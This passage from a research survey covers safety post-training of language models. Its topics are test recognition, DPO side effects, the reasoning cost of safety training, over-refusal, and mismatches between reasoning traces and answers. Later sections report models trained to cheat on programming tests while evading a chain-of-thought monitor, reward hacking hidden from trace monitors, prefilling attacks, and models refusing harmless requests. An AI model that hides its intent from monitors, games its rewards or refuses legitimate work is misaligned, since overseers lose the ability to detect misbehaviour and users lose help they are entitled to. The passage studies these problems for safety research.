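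Twenty-four of the 37 models did better than chance. Qwen3-14B scored highest, at 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Instruction tuning raised scores by 0.05 to 0.17, while turning on Qwen3's thinking mode made no reliable difference.

Much of the models' ability to recognise tests seems to depend on the tests' formatting. When the researchers used 5,733 prompts that separated the format of a benchmark question from its purpose, the best score fell to 0.622, and Gemma 2 9B's fell from 0.676 to 0.508. A developer could therefore make a test harder to recognise by writing its prompts the way users write.

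To see whether recognising a test affects models' behaviour, Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 HarmBench requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0 per cent of the original requests, 13.2 per cent when told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2 per cent when told that the situation was real. The models may become more careful whenever an introduction makes the stakes explicit, so this experiment is weak evidence that they behave well only when tested.

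The scoring method also affected the results here. Of 140 changes in compliance, 21 were statistically significant when scored by a grader model, but only one was when scored by a search for refusal keywords.

Post-training can make a model better at recognising tests. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (*Anatomy of Post-Training*, 2026) found that preference training had unintentionally made Llama 3.1 8B better at naming the benchmark a question came from. They discovered this by looking for side effects in the training data.

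### Tracing side effects to training examples

Ordinary evaluation finds only the problems that someone thought to test for. Bhalla and colleagues, most of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, tried to predict side effects before preference training began. They used Dolci, the data behind Olmo 3. According to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, Dolci contains about 260,000 pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

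They started with Llama 3.1 8B after SFT on Dolci and trained a sparse autoencoder on its activations. This tool breaks activations down into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept, such as refusing or adding links. The researchers grouped related features into concepts and sorted the response pairs by topic. For each pair i and concept m, they calculated

u = (features of m active in the preferred response − features of m active in the rejected one) / (all features of m).

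They then compared the average u within a topic with the average elsewhere. Suppose refusal has four features. In a pair about a fictional drug deal, the rejected response refuses and activates three of them, while the preferred response plays along and activates none, so u is −0.75. If u averages −0.5 for such stories and +0.1 elsewhere, the difference is −0.6, and they would predict that DPO will make the model refuse these stories less often.

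To check the predictions, the researchers ran DPO and compared the model's responses before and after. The predictions for concepts across the whole dataset closely fitted the actual changes, with an R² of 0.9, where 1 would be perfect. For behaviours tied to particular kinds of prompt, R² was 0.58. The test prompts also came from Dolci, so predictions for very different prompts may be less accurate.

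The most serious finding was that preference training with DPO made four models, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters, comply with more harmful requests. Their general benchmark scores improved and they refused fewer harmless requests, so a developer who measured only capability and over-refusal would have seen only improvement. The researchers traced part of the change to pairs in which the preferred response accepted a fictional excuse and the rejected one refused. Sun, Conmy and Engels likewise found in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* that Olmo 3 7B's safety-related values grew stronger during SFT and weaker during DPO.

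The model also showed side effects that hardly anyone would have tested for. It began to praise users for nonsensical theories of physics and to invent links when asked about sensitive subjects. It also became more likely to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

The researchers tried several fixes. They could remove the responsible examples, or they could change the reward from r to

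r′ = r − λs,

where s measures how strongly a response expresses the unwanted concept and λ sets the size of the penalty. Reversing the sign encourages a concept, such as refusing harmful requests. Changing the reward was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones, and it kept much of the capability gained from DPO. Removing examples can only stop the data from teaching the wrong lesson, whereas the reward can also teach the right one.

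An earlier experiment fits that explanation. Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* describes a classifier that identified the preference pairs responsible for harmful compliance in OLMo 2 7B. Removing those pairs reduced the behaviour by 63 per cent, and swapping their preferred and rejected responses reduced it by 78 per cent.

The narrower problems were harder to fix. The researchers tried to correct four, including the physics flattery and the fan fiction. Only the rate of invented links improved by a statistically reliable amount, and it was still higher than before DPO.

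Ai2 (2026) attributed the project's success to its own release of the individual preference pairs, intermediate checkpoints and training recipes. Access to a single training stage may not be enough. For example, removing the relevant preference pairs didn't stop DPO from encouraging fan fiction, and the researchers found a much larger group of similar examples in the earlier SFT data.

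## What does late safety training cost in reasoning and helpfulness?

Late safety training can make a model worse at hard problems and more likely to refuse harmless requests. These effects vary greatly in size. In one experiment, the model reasoned worse afterward than it had before its reasoning training, while in others scores hardly changed.

Sun and colleagues define the safety tax as

T = max(0, J₀ − J₁),

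where J₀ and J₁ are the model's average scores on harmless reasoning tasks before and after safety training. Refusing a maths problem lowers J₁ just as a wrong answer does, so a measured tax can include over-refusal as well as lost ability.

### The Safety Tax experiment

Huang and colleagues published the experiment that gave the tax its name in March 2025. They started from s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and ran five passes of full fine-tuning over 1,000 harmful requests. They trained one copy on DirectRefusal, which has one-line reasoning traces, and another on harmful requests from SafeChain, which has long ones.

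| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA (%) | MATH-500 (%) | Reasoning average (%) | Harmful responses, BeaverTails (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct model, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B + DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B + SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful responses, but the model then scored lower than the original instruct model on all three reasoning tests. On AIME it went from solving 12 problems to 4, while the instruct model solved 5. AIME is a tiny test, but the model also solved 214 fewer of the 500 problems in MATH-500, a drop too large to be chance. SafeChain harmed reasoning much less, but it also improved safety much less, and the model still gave harmful responses nearly twice as often as the instruct model.

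Two other 32-billion-parameter reasoning models lost about 15 points on GPQA after DirectRefusal. After SafeChain, the GPQA score of one of them, LIMO-32B, fell from 49.5 to 41.4 per cent, while its harmful-response rate went from 29.5 to 30.5 per cent. Because LIMO-32B lost reasoning ability without becoming safer, this looks more like ordinary damage from unsuitable training data than a trade-off.

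Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Wang and colleagues' survey defines the tax as something safety training "will inevitably" cause. Huang and colleagues' experiment supports a narrower claim, because it tested only SFT, used safety data with no harmless requests, and did not measure over-refusal.

The size of the loss is also uncertain. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated the training of s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal, apparently with the same recipe. The GPQA score again fell to 35.4 per cent, but the MATH-500 score fell to 74.4 per cent rather than the earlier 48.8. The two teams share a member, so such a large difference probably didn't arise because one team misunderstood the other's method.

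### The same datasets with LoRA

Lee and colleagues compared ThinkSafe with several other methods, including DirectRefusal and SafeChain, and used LoRA for all of them. They did not test STAR-1 on the two largest models. The table gives the average percentage score on AIME 2024, GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA.

| Model | Original | DirectRefusal | SafeChain | STAR-1 | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
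| Qwen3-0.6B | 45.0 | 40.6 | 39.9 | 41.7 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.9 | 64.0 | 60.9 | 65.0 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.5 | 74.3 | 73.9 | 74.6 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.1 | 78.0 | 78.7 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.6 | 81.8 | 79.1 | – | 82.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.7 | 82.4 | 79.8 | – | 82.9 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 53.8 | 52.9 | 53.5 | 52.2 | 57.3 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 69.2 | 67.6 | 69.3 | 68.2 | 69.6 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 67.7 | 62.9 | 64.1 | 64.5 | 67.6 |

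The next table covers safety and helpfulness. Each cell gives two percentages, first the average harmful-response rate on HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, then the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that the model refused.

| Model | Original | DirectRefusal | SafeChain | STAR-1 | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 62.6 / 5.2 | 30.7 / 83.6 | 60.4 / 0.0 | 48.4 / 22.4 | 37.4 / 6.4 |
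| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.6 / 1.2 | 26.7 / 61.6 | 49.6 / 1.6 | 30.6 / 10.8 | 22.5 / 2.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.8 / 0.8 | 24.2 / 32.0 | 41.5 / 2.0 | 24.9 / 6.8 | 5.8 / 2.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0 / 0.4 | 18.1 / 37.6 | 38.9 / 1.2 | 18.3 / 6.8 | 5.6 / 1.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.7 / 1.6 | 15.1 / 35.2 | 43.7 / 1.2 | – | 3.3 / 2.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.8 / 1.6 | 13.3 / 39.2 | 42.0 / 0.8 | – | 6.0 / 4.4 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 67.0 / 0.0 | 66.4 / 8.4 | 61.0 / 0.4 | 63.1 / 1.2 | 55.9 / 1.2 |
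| R1-Distill-7B | 57.9 / 1.2 | 45.4 / 43.6 | 50.5 / 0.4 | 49.9 / 2.4 | 39.2 / 0.4 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 52.0 / 0.4 | 21.9 / 50.0 | 44.4 / 1.6 | 14.1 / 12.0 | 24.9 / 1.6 |

DirectRefusal training lowered Qwen3-4B's reasoning score by only 0.2 points, but it raised the share of harmless prompts the model refused from 0.8 to 32 per cent. For Qwen3-0.6B, that share rose from 5.2 to 83.6 per cent. Refusals did not keep falling with model size, as the 32-billion-parameter model still refused 39.2 per cent of harmless prompts.

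SafeChain, by contrast, caused almost no over-refusal, but it lowered the reasoning average of the two largest models by about 3 points and made five of the six Qwen3 models more harmful. The harmful-response rates of the four largest all rose from well below 40 per cent to roughly 40 per cent, possibly because the data made them behave more like the less safe teacher model that generated it.

Safety training probably didn't improve Qwen3-8B's reasoning, even though its GPQA score rose by at least 7 points with each method tested. One of those methods was DirectRefusal, and its one-line refusals can't have taught the model graduate-level science. The original model was more likely losing marks for some other reason, such as the format of its answers. In the same runs, its AIME score changed by between −4.2 and +0.4 points.

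Lee and colleagues also tested SafePath, which trains the model to begin its trace with "Let's think about safety first" on harmful prompts and does not train the rest of the trace. With its usual 400 examples, SafePath preserved reasoning but hardly improved safety. When they used it to train Qwen3-8B on ThinkSafe's much larger set of prompts, the average harmful-response rate fell to 14.7 per cent and the average reasoning score stayed at 78.4, so more safety training does not always weaken reasoning further.

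### What explains the difference?

DirectRefusal cost s1.1-32B 31 points of reasoning in one study and Qwen3-4B almost nothing in another. Several things changed between the two.

| | Huang and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Weights trained | All of them | Rank-32 additions to two matrices in each attention layer |
| Learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| Models | Three 32B models | Qwen3 and R1-Distill, 0.6B to 32B |
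| Stated source of DirectRefusal prompts | BeaverTails | WildJailbreak |
| SafeChain examples | 1,000, all harmful | 40,000, more than half harmless |

The comparison therefore cannot show which change protected reasoning. Even the second study's learning rate is not quite certain, because Lee and colleagues say they kept each competing method's original settings. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights.

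The best evidence is about how the training data is worded. Xie and colleagues had s1.1-7B rewrite the traces and answers in three safety datasets in its own words. If a rewritten passage was too long or turned into commentary on the task, they kept the original. They fully fine-tuned one copy of the model on the original data and another on the rewritten data, using the same settings. One of the datasets, R1-ACT, contains harmful and harmless requests. Its traces follow a fixed pattern: understand the request, judge whether it is harmful, then decide what to do.

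| Training data | Reasoning, original data (%) | Reasoning, rewritten data (%) | Safe responses, original data (%) | Safe responses, rewritten data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Before safety training, the model scored 57.8 per cent for reasoning and 38.3 per cent for safety. Rewriting the responses recovered 30 of the 39 reasoning points lost with DirectRefusal, but lowered safety by about 3 points. The prompts and training settings were the same, so the responses caused most of the loss. It is less clear which property of the responses was responsible, because rewriting a one-line trace probably makes it both longer and more familiar.

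The amount of unfamiliar data also mattered. As Xie and colleagues increased the number of original DirectRefusal examples, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 56.6 to 16.4 per cent. In another test, they kept the total at 600 examples, and accuracy rose from 29.0 to 66.4 per cent as they increased the share of rewritten examples from zero to 100 per cent.

One weakness of these scores is that Xie and colleagues limited each response to 5,000 tokens, including the trace. Before any safety training, s1.1-7B scored 28.7 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, which is half the 57.4 per cent of the instruct model it came from. It may have run out of tokens or failed to give its answer in the expected form, since it had probably not lost half its knowledge. Safety training could have made either problem worse.

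The evidence on low-rank updates is less consistent. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that LoRA avoided most of the damage from full fine-tuning on DirectRefusal. Xie and colleagues tried QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a compressed copy of the model, and saw no loss of reasoning with DirectRefusal. But the model's three safety scores were identical to those before safety training, so the training seems to have had almost no effect. QLoRA on the rewritten data worked much better, with 98.7 per cent safe responses and a reasoning average of 59.2 per cent. That run also used a lower learning rate and three times as many passes over the data as the full fine-tuning, so the low rank may not fully explain the result.

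LoRA does not guarantee that a model will keep its reasoning ability. Lee and colleagues also used LoRA in the runs where training on refusals without reasoning traces, or on data from an R1-Distill model, lowered a Qwen3 model's average reasoning score by about 20 points.

The effect on reasoning also depends on the model. With LoRA and the same DirectRefusal data, Qwen3-8B's reasoning average rose by 1.9 points, while R1-Distill-8B's fell by 4.7. R1-Distill-8B started out twice as harmful as Qwen3-8B, so the training had more behaviour to change. R1-Distill-1.5B lost only 0.9 points, but its harmful-response rate barely changed.

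None of these three studies varied the learning rate alone, so they don't show whether Huang and colleagues could have avoided much of the tax by training all the weights at a lower learning rate. A direct test would train s1.1-32B on one dataset with full fine-tuning and with LoRA, at several learning rates, and compare the runs that reach the same level of safety. The safety levels need to match because a run that teaches the model nothing also does no damage to its other abilities.

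### Why models start refusing harmless requests

Fine-tuning a model on one prompt also changes its responses to similar prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracked this effect during the safety training of Qwen2.5-1.5B. In the early and middle stages, the probability of refusing even an ordinary prompt rose to about 10 per cent. The model has to learn which requests it should not refuse, and data consisting only of harmful requests gives it no examples of these.

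If the word "kill" appears in 40 harmful training requests and no harmless ones, a model can handle all 40 correctly by refusing whenever the word appears, without learning to distinguish killing a dog from killing a Python process. If the trainer adds 40 harmless requests with the same word, the word alone no longer predicts the right response, and the model has to use the rest of the sentence. A model could similarly learn to refuse short questions if most of the harmful requests are short questions and most of the harmless ones are long tasks, although the studies discussed here do not test that.

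Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* by removing the harm from harmful training requests and leaving the rest. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one for steps to open the cabinet and retrieve them legally. They then took an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 8B that normally refuses very little and fine-tuned it on the original harmful requests.

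The model refused all of the harmless versions after training, compared with 3.6 per cent before. Even with 80 per cent of the loss weight on ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, it refused 71.4 per cent. It refused 45.4 per cent when the researchers reworded the requests to be much less like the training data.

Refusals also spread to requests with no obvious connection to harm. In the same study, a model trained on harmful requests and about 22,000 Alpaca examples refused 95.8 per cent of GSM8K's school maths problems. Anyone measuring only accuracy would have mistaken these refusals for a near-total loss of mathematical ability. Refusals could also explain some of the accuracy lost in the Safety Tax experiment. Xue and Mirzasoleiman saw their fully fine-tuned models refuse programming problems, and Huang and colleagues did not report how many of their models'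 wrong answers were refusals. However, the maths result comes from a model that does not write long reasoning traces, and the researchers detected its refusals by searching for stock phrases.

The wording of the refusals matters as well as the choice of prompts. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split typical refusals into a stock sentence, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and an explanation of the problem. They trained several base models on the same 256 safety prompts and 1,024 ordinary instructions, changing only the format of the refusals.

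Llama 3.1 8B helped with 39 per cent of XSTest's harmless prompts when trained with the stock sentence first. Moving the sentence to the end raised this to 60 per cent, and leaving it out raised it to 71 per cent. One model trained with the sentence refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. The version trained on explanations alone explained how to do it, but declined to help blow up a house.

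A model can easily learn a stock opening and use it for any alarming prompt, whereas an explanation has to mention something specific about the request. Kim and Kim found further support for this by making the explanations less specific. Models trained on explanations that named the harmful act helped with 80 per cent of the harmless prompts, compared with 66 per cent when the explanations used only phrases such as "this kind of behavior".

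This may be why DirectRefusal does so badly on XSTest. Its trace is always the same stock sentence, and it comes before everything else. Xie and colleagues found that training s1.1-7B on just ten DirectRefusal examples raised its share of safe responses from 38.3 to 89.3 per cent, but also raised its refusal rate on XSTest's harmless prompts from zero to 48 per cent. After 1,000 examples, that refusal rate was 50 per cent. Since ten examples caused almost as much over-refusal as 1,000, using less data would not have prevented it.

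### Remedies for over-refusal

The most direct remedy is to add harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. Xue, Qi and colleagues replaced the 22,000 Alpaca examples with 248 harmless requests derived from the harmful training data. Refusals of GSM8K problems fell from 95.8 to 1.0 per cent, and refusals of database queries from 99.1 to 5.4 per cent. Closer matches worked better on Koala, a set of everyday requests, where the model refused 21.1 per cent of prompts after training on the closest matches and 54.6 per cent after training on looser ones.

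With the matched requests, the model still refused 59.2 per cent of the hard prompts in OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal. RL gave similar results on those prompts, with 98.5 per cent refused using Alpaca and 57.1 per cent using the matched requests, but it did not cause the model to refuse maths problems in either case.

Reasoning models can also learn from traces that explain why a request that sounds dangerous is harmless. *FalseReject* (2025) is a dataset of such requests with structured reasoning. Reasoning models trained on a mixture that included this dataset became much safer and still answered nearly all the harmless prompts in FalseReject's tests. R1-ACT works in a similar way. After training on the full R1-ACT set, s1.1-7B refused 18.8 per cent of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 56.2 per cent after training on ten of the set's harmful examples alone.

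Sun and colleagues took the harmless prompts for their RL training from FalseReject. Rewarding the model for helping with these prompts lowered its refusal rate on XSTest from 42 to 10 per cent, but only from 65 to 39 per cent on FalseReject's own test prompts. Those test prompts are presumably the closest to the training data, so training on similar prompts does not guarantee that a model will answer difficult ones.

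The table compares four remedies. The figures come from different models and tests, so only the direction and rough size of the changes are comparable.

| Remedy | Harmless prompts refused, before → after (%) | Harmful responses, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Add 915 harmless look-alikes to STAR-1 | 31.1 → 21.9 | 6.0 → 9.7 |
| Replace Alpaca with 248 matched requests (Xue, Qi and colleagues) | 57.2 → 21.1 | 1.4 → 8.0 |
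| Remove the stock refusal sentence (Kim and Kim) | 61 → 29 | 2 → 6 |
| Reward help with harmless prompts (Sun and colleagues) | 47.7 → 22.3 | 1.0 → 3.9 |

Every remedy reduced refusals of harmless prompts by much more than it increased harmful responses, but each had some drawback. Kim and Kim's result is the most favourable, because their models trained on explanations alone were no easier to jailbreak and gave no more harmful responses to another set of harmful requests.

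### Is the tax inherent?

Late safety training need not cause a large loss of reasoning ability. ThinkSafe reduced Qwen3-32B's average harmful-response rate from 25.8 to 6.0 per cent, while the model's average reasoning score went from 82.7 to 82.9. In Sun and colleagues' RL experiments, average general-ability scores changed by less than 1.5 points at each of three model sizes, rising in two and falling in one. Including maths and coding tasks in the training helped. Without them, the 7-billion-parameter model solved six fewer of LiveCodeBench's 166 problems.

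These successes don't extend to every model. Qwen3 already had useful refusals for late training to recover. R1-Distill-8B had fewer, and Lee and colleagues found no method that gave it both the best safety and intact reasoning. STAR-1 reduced its harmful-response rate to 14.1 per cent but lowered its reasoning score by 3.2 points, while ThinkSafe barely affected reasoning but left the harmful-response rate at 24.9 per cent. A developer choosing among these methods would have to trade safety against reasoning, though a better method might remove that trade-off.

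A small loss of helpfulness is harder to avoid than a loss of reasoning ability. ThinkSafe raised refusals of harmless prompts in eight of the nine models in the tables. The changes in the Qwen3 models were all increases, of two to seven of XSTest's 250 prompts, though each is too small to mean much individually. In principle, a model can become safer without reasoning any worse. But some increase in refusals of harmless prompts is to be expected, because some harmless requests look almost exactly like harmful ones, and a model that cannot tell them apart can refuse more of the harmful ones only by also refusing more of the harmless ones.

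## Where does the added safety fail to reach?

Most safety training uses single English requests that the model answers in its usual mode. A model can handle these safely and still write harmful material in its reasoning trace, become less safe when a user turns reasoning off, comply with harmful requests in another language, or misbehave while working as an agent.

### When the trace and the answer disagree

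Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, measured how often a model's reasoning trace and its answer differ on safety. For each response to a harmful request, they label the trace (r) and the answer (s) as 1 if safe and 0 if unsafe. Their metric, DSAR, is the share of responses in which r ≠ s.

A safety grader, Qwen3Guard, labels the answer. The trace counts as safe if Qwen3Guard passes it as a whole, or if it contains at least one safety-aware sentence, meaning one that identifies the harmful purpose and gives it as a reason to refuse, stop or suggest something safer. Another model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, identifies these sentences, and its labels agreed with people's 95 per cent of the time. This definition of a safe trace is lenient, because a trace that names a poison for the neighbour's dog and then decides to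 refuse would count as safe.

The researchers tested five open models on StrongREJECT and on 500 harmful requests from SafeChain. They then repeated the tests with a prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes a harmful start to the trace and the model continues from it. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Safety-aware traces, StrongREJECT | Safe answers, StrongREJECT | DSAR, StrongREJECT: normal → prefilled | DSAR, SafeChain: normal → prefilled |
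|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 8B | 89.1 | 99.4 | 5.8 → 37.4 | 20.8 → 31.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 49.8 | 53.0 | 23.6 → 28.8 | 22.4 → 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 90.7 | 99.4 | 2.6 → 33.2 | 15.0 → 34.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 65.8 | 61.0 | 26.2 → 25.6 | 20.2 → 22.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 → 1.6 | 5.8 → 10.8 |

Prefilling did more damage to traces than to answers. Gemma still answered 97.4 per cent of the StrongREJECT requests safely under attack, so nearly all of its mismatches were harmful traces followed by safe answers. A model that reasoned harmfully and then complied every time would have a DSAR of zero, so a low DSAR does not prove that a model is safe. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's DSAR hardly changed on StrongREJECT because its traces and answers both became less safe.

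Zhou and colleagues call the mismatch "deceptive safety alignment", but their metric measures inconsistency and doesn't show that a model intended to mislead anyone. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a study of open-weight reasoning models, proposes that such divergence is a side effect of training rather than intentional deception. A model may also settle on its answer before it writes most of the trace. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) cites research in which the final answer to easier problems could often be read from a model's internal state at the first few tokens. A model that was already going to refuse could still write several paragraphs about poisons without concealing anything.

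The researchers also compared three models' activations for harmful and harmless prompts at two points, just before the trace and just before the answer. In the deeper layers, the activations for the two kinds of prompt were much more alike before the trace than before the answer. The researchers suggest that RL causes this because it rewards safe answers but does not supervise the trace.

That explanation is doubtful for these models. DeepSeek made the R1-Distill models with SFT, and its safety reward for R1 scored both the trace and the answer. By the time a model starts its answer, it has also processed a whole trace about the request, which would separate harmful prompts from harmless ones under any kind of training. The pattern also appeared in gpt-oss-20b, where traces and answers almost never disagreed on StrongREJECT.

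### Rewarding the trace

Their remedy, SARA, builds on RECAP, which makes a model continue from flawed reasoning but rewards only the answer. SARA's reward for a harmful prompt is

R = ½ · R_trace · R_early + ½ · R_answer.

A safety model scores the trace and the answer from 0 to 1. R_early is 1 − k/N, where N is the number of sentences in the trace and k is the number before the first safety-aware sentence. If the trace has no safety-aware sentence, R_early is 0.

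Suppose a 20-sentence trace scores 0.9 and leads to a perfect refusal. If recognition of the harm first appears in the third sentence, R_early is 0.9 and the total reward is about 0.91. If it first appears in the seventeenth, the total falls to 0.59, and if it never appears, the total is 0.5. For harmless prompts, the reward depends only on how far the answer avoids refusing.

The researchers trained two models on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, half of them with a misleading start to the trace. In the results below, the first three columns come from StrongREJECT under the prefilling attack, and the last is a helpfulness score on OR-Bench's hard prompts. Higher scores are better in every column.

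| Model | Training | Safety-aware traces (%) | Safe answers (%) | Trace and answer agree (%) | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | None | 53.4 | 87.9 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| | SFT on SafeChain | 23.6 | 80.8 | 46.7 | 83.2 |
| | RECAP | 57.8 | 99.4 | 70.9 | 67.0 |
| | SARA | 75.1 | 97.4 | 85.3 | 91.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | None | 32.9 | 53.7 | 74.4 | 97.8 |
| | SFT on SafeChain | 37.7 | 63.6 | 67.1 | 69.3 |
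| | RECAP | 70.9 | 99.0 | 80.5 | 99.6 |
| | SARA | 77.0 | 95.9 | 84.7 | 96.8 |

SARA produced the best traces under attack but lowered answer safety by 2 or 3 points. Both models stayed within about a point of their original accuracy on school mathematics and general knowledge. Without an attack, SARA had little advantage over RECAP. On SafeChain's requests, RECAP cut the Qwen3 model's mismatches from 15.0 to 3.7 per cent, and SARA cut them to 3.6. For the 14-billion-parameter model, RECAP did slightly better. Rewarding safe answers alone therefore removed most of the inconsistency in ordinary use, which is further evidence against the view that answer-only rewards cause the inconsistency.

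SARA's lead on traces may also be partly due to grading, because the same model identified safety-aware sentences in both training and the final tests. Both methods also left the Qwen3 model very vulnerable to H-CoT, an attack that exploits the model's reasoning. Under this attack, it answered safely 52 per cent of the time after SARA and 50 per cent after RECAP, up from 16 per cent.

### Do rewarded traces become less informative?

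Many researchers advise against rewarding traces at all. A trace can help people catch misbehaviour only if it reflects what the model is about to do, and a model under pressure to write acceptable traces may learn to write them even when it is about to misbehave. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, cite an experiment in which monitoring traces caught far more cheating on programming tasks than monitoring actions alone, until training against the monitor taught the models to hide their intent. For this reason, they left the trace out of their own rewards.

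In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to pass visible programming tests while evading a monitor that read its traces. The monitor then caught only 1.4 per cent of the solutions that passed the visible tests by cheating.

They recovered some of the lost information with a further stage of RL. For a prompt x, the model writes n traces z₁ to zₙ, each with an output. The reward for a trace z and its output o is

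[log p(o | x, z) − log(average of p(o | x, zₖ) over all n traces)] / length of o.

The numerator is high when the output is much more likely after its own trace than after the others. Suppose one trace plans to hard-code the expected result and another plans a real solution. If hard-coded output has a probability of 0.9 after the first trace and 0.1 after the second, the average is 0.5 and the numerator is log(0.9/0.5), or 0.59. If both traces were vague and gave hard-coded output a probability of 0.5, the reward would be zero. A penalty also keeps the model from changing which outputs follow a given trace, so it can't easily invent a private code.

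After this stage, the monitor caught 37.4 per cent of the cheating and wrongly flagged 3.9 per cent of the other solutions. Rewarding longer traces raised detection to only 3.9 per cent. The method also helped after training for brevity, which had made gpt-oss-120b's traces less complete and harder to follow. On one science test, it recovered 56 per cent of that loss and kept 80 per cent of the reduction in tokens. This is relevant to SafeWork-R1, whose developer shortened its traces partly to make them safer.

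Reasoning traces can become less informative even when they are left out of the reward. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) rewarded only the output, but the reward favoured the wrong behaviour. In one task, the prompt set a word limit and the reward went to responses that exceeded it. The models learned to write up to three times the limit while still reasoning in their traces about how to stay within it. Across three tasks and three open models, including gpt-oss-20b, a monitor reading the traces flagged only 18 per cent of the cheating.

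SARA puts less pressure on a model to hide harmful reasoning than the Qwen2.5 experiment did, because a harmful answer never earns more than a refusal. A model can get the full reward without hiding anything, by reasoning safely and refusing. But SARA adds the scores for the trace and the answer, so a reassuring trace followed by a harmful answer can still earn up to half the reward. The main experiments with SARA don't test whether harm can still be detected from the trace when the answer is harmful. Anyone using SARA would want to check this on attacks that still succeed.

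### Turning reasoning on and off

Many open reasoning models have one mode that writes a trace before answering and another that answers directly. According to *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), developers usually put a control marker in the prompt and use SFT to teach the model how to respond to each marker. Both modes use the same weights, but a model that refuses a request in one mode may not refuse it in the other.

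A trace gives the model a chance to notice that a request is harmful before it starts to answer, but it also leaves room for self-jailbreaking, in which the model invents innocent explanations for the request. Turning off the trace can therefore help if the model tends to invent such explanations. It can also make the model less safe if safety training taught it to refuse after identifying the harm in its trace, because it removes the text that usually leads to the refusal.

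Evidence on whether thinking makes models safer is mixed. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning was much safer with thinking on, but *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) reports the opposite for Qwen3 on 2,000 harmful requests from WildJailbreak. Thinking raised the harmful-response rate from 32.3 to 35.6 per cent in the 14-billion-parameter model and from 30.9 to 41.5 per cent in the 32-billion-parameter model. The 8-billion-parameter model also got worse.

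*SafeRBench* (2025) found that the effect of thinking on safety varied with model size even within the Qwen3 family. Thinking made the 0.6-billion-parameter model riskier, mid-sized models safer, and the 235-billion-parameter model riskier. The paper suggests that small models reason too poorly to benefit, while the largest tends to help whatever the request, which makes its unsafe answers more usable. The mid-sized result is hard to reconcile with the WildJailbreak results, where models between the smallest and largest of these sizes became more harmful. One possible reason is that WildJailbreak's disguised requests contain excuses that the model can develop in its trace.

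In agents, the effect of thinking also depends on where the attack comes from. *Risky-Bench* (2026) tested four models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2, with and without thinking. Thinking consistently made them more vulnerable to attacks hidden in tool output or in the agent's own code. It did much less harm when the attack came from the surrounding environment, and sometimes helped. For harmful instructions from the user, the effect depended on the model.

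Turning thinking off doesn't remove all the reasoning. Qwen3-8B still wrote about 4,000 tokens per competition mathematics problem in its direct mode, so comparisons between modes may understate the effect of having no reasoning. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) tries to separate the modes more fully by giving each its own MLP layers while they share the attention layers. That could make safety training in one mode harder to transfer to the other. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's rank-1 safety updates were all in MLP layers, and in such a model an update to one mode's MLP layers would leave the other's unchanged.

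For ordinary hybrid models, the obvious remedy is to include both modes in the safety data and test both afterwards. Even so, a large gap remained between Lightning's two modes after Scale AI's training improved both.

### Other languages

Safety data is mostly English, and a model that refuses a request in English may comply when the request is translated. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) introduces MSafeTemp, a large multilingual dataset built to measure and reduce this gap.

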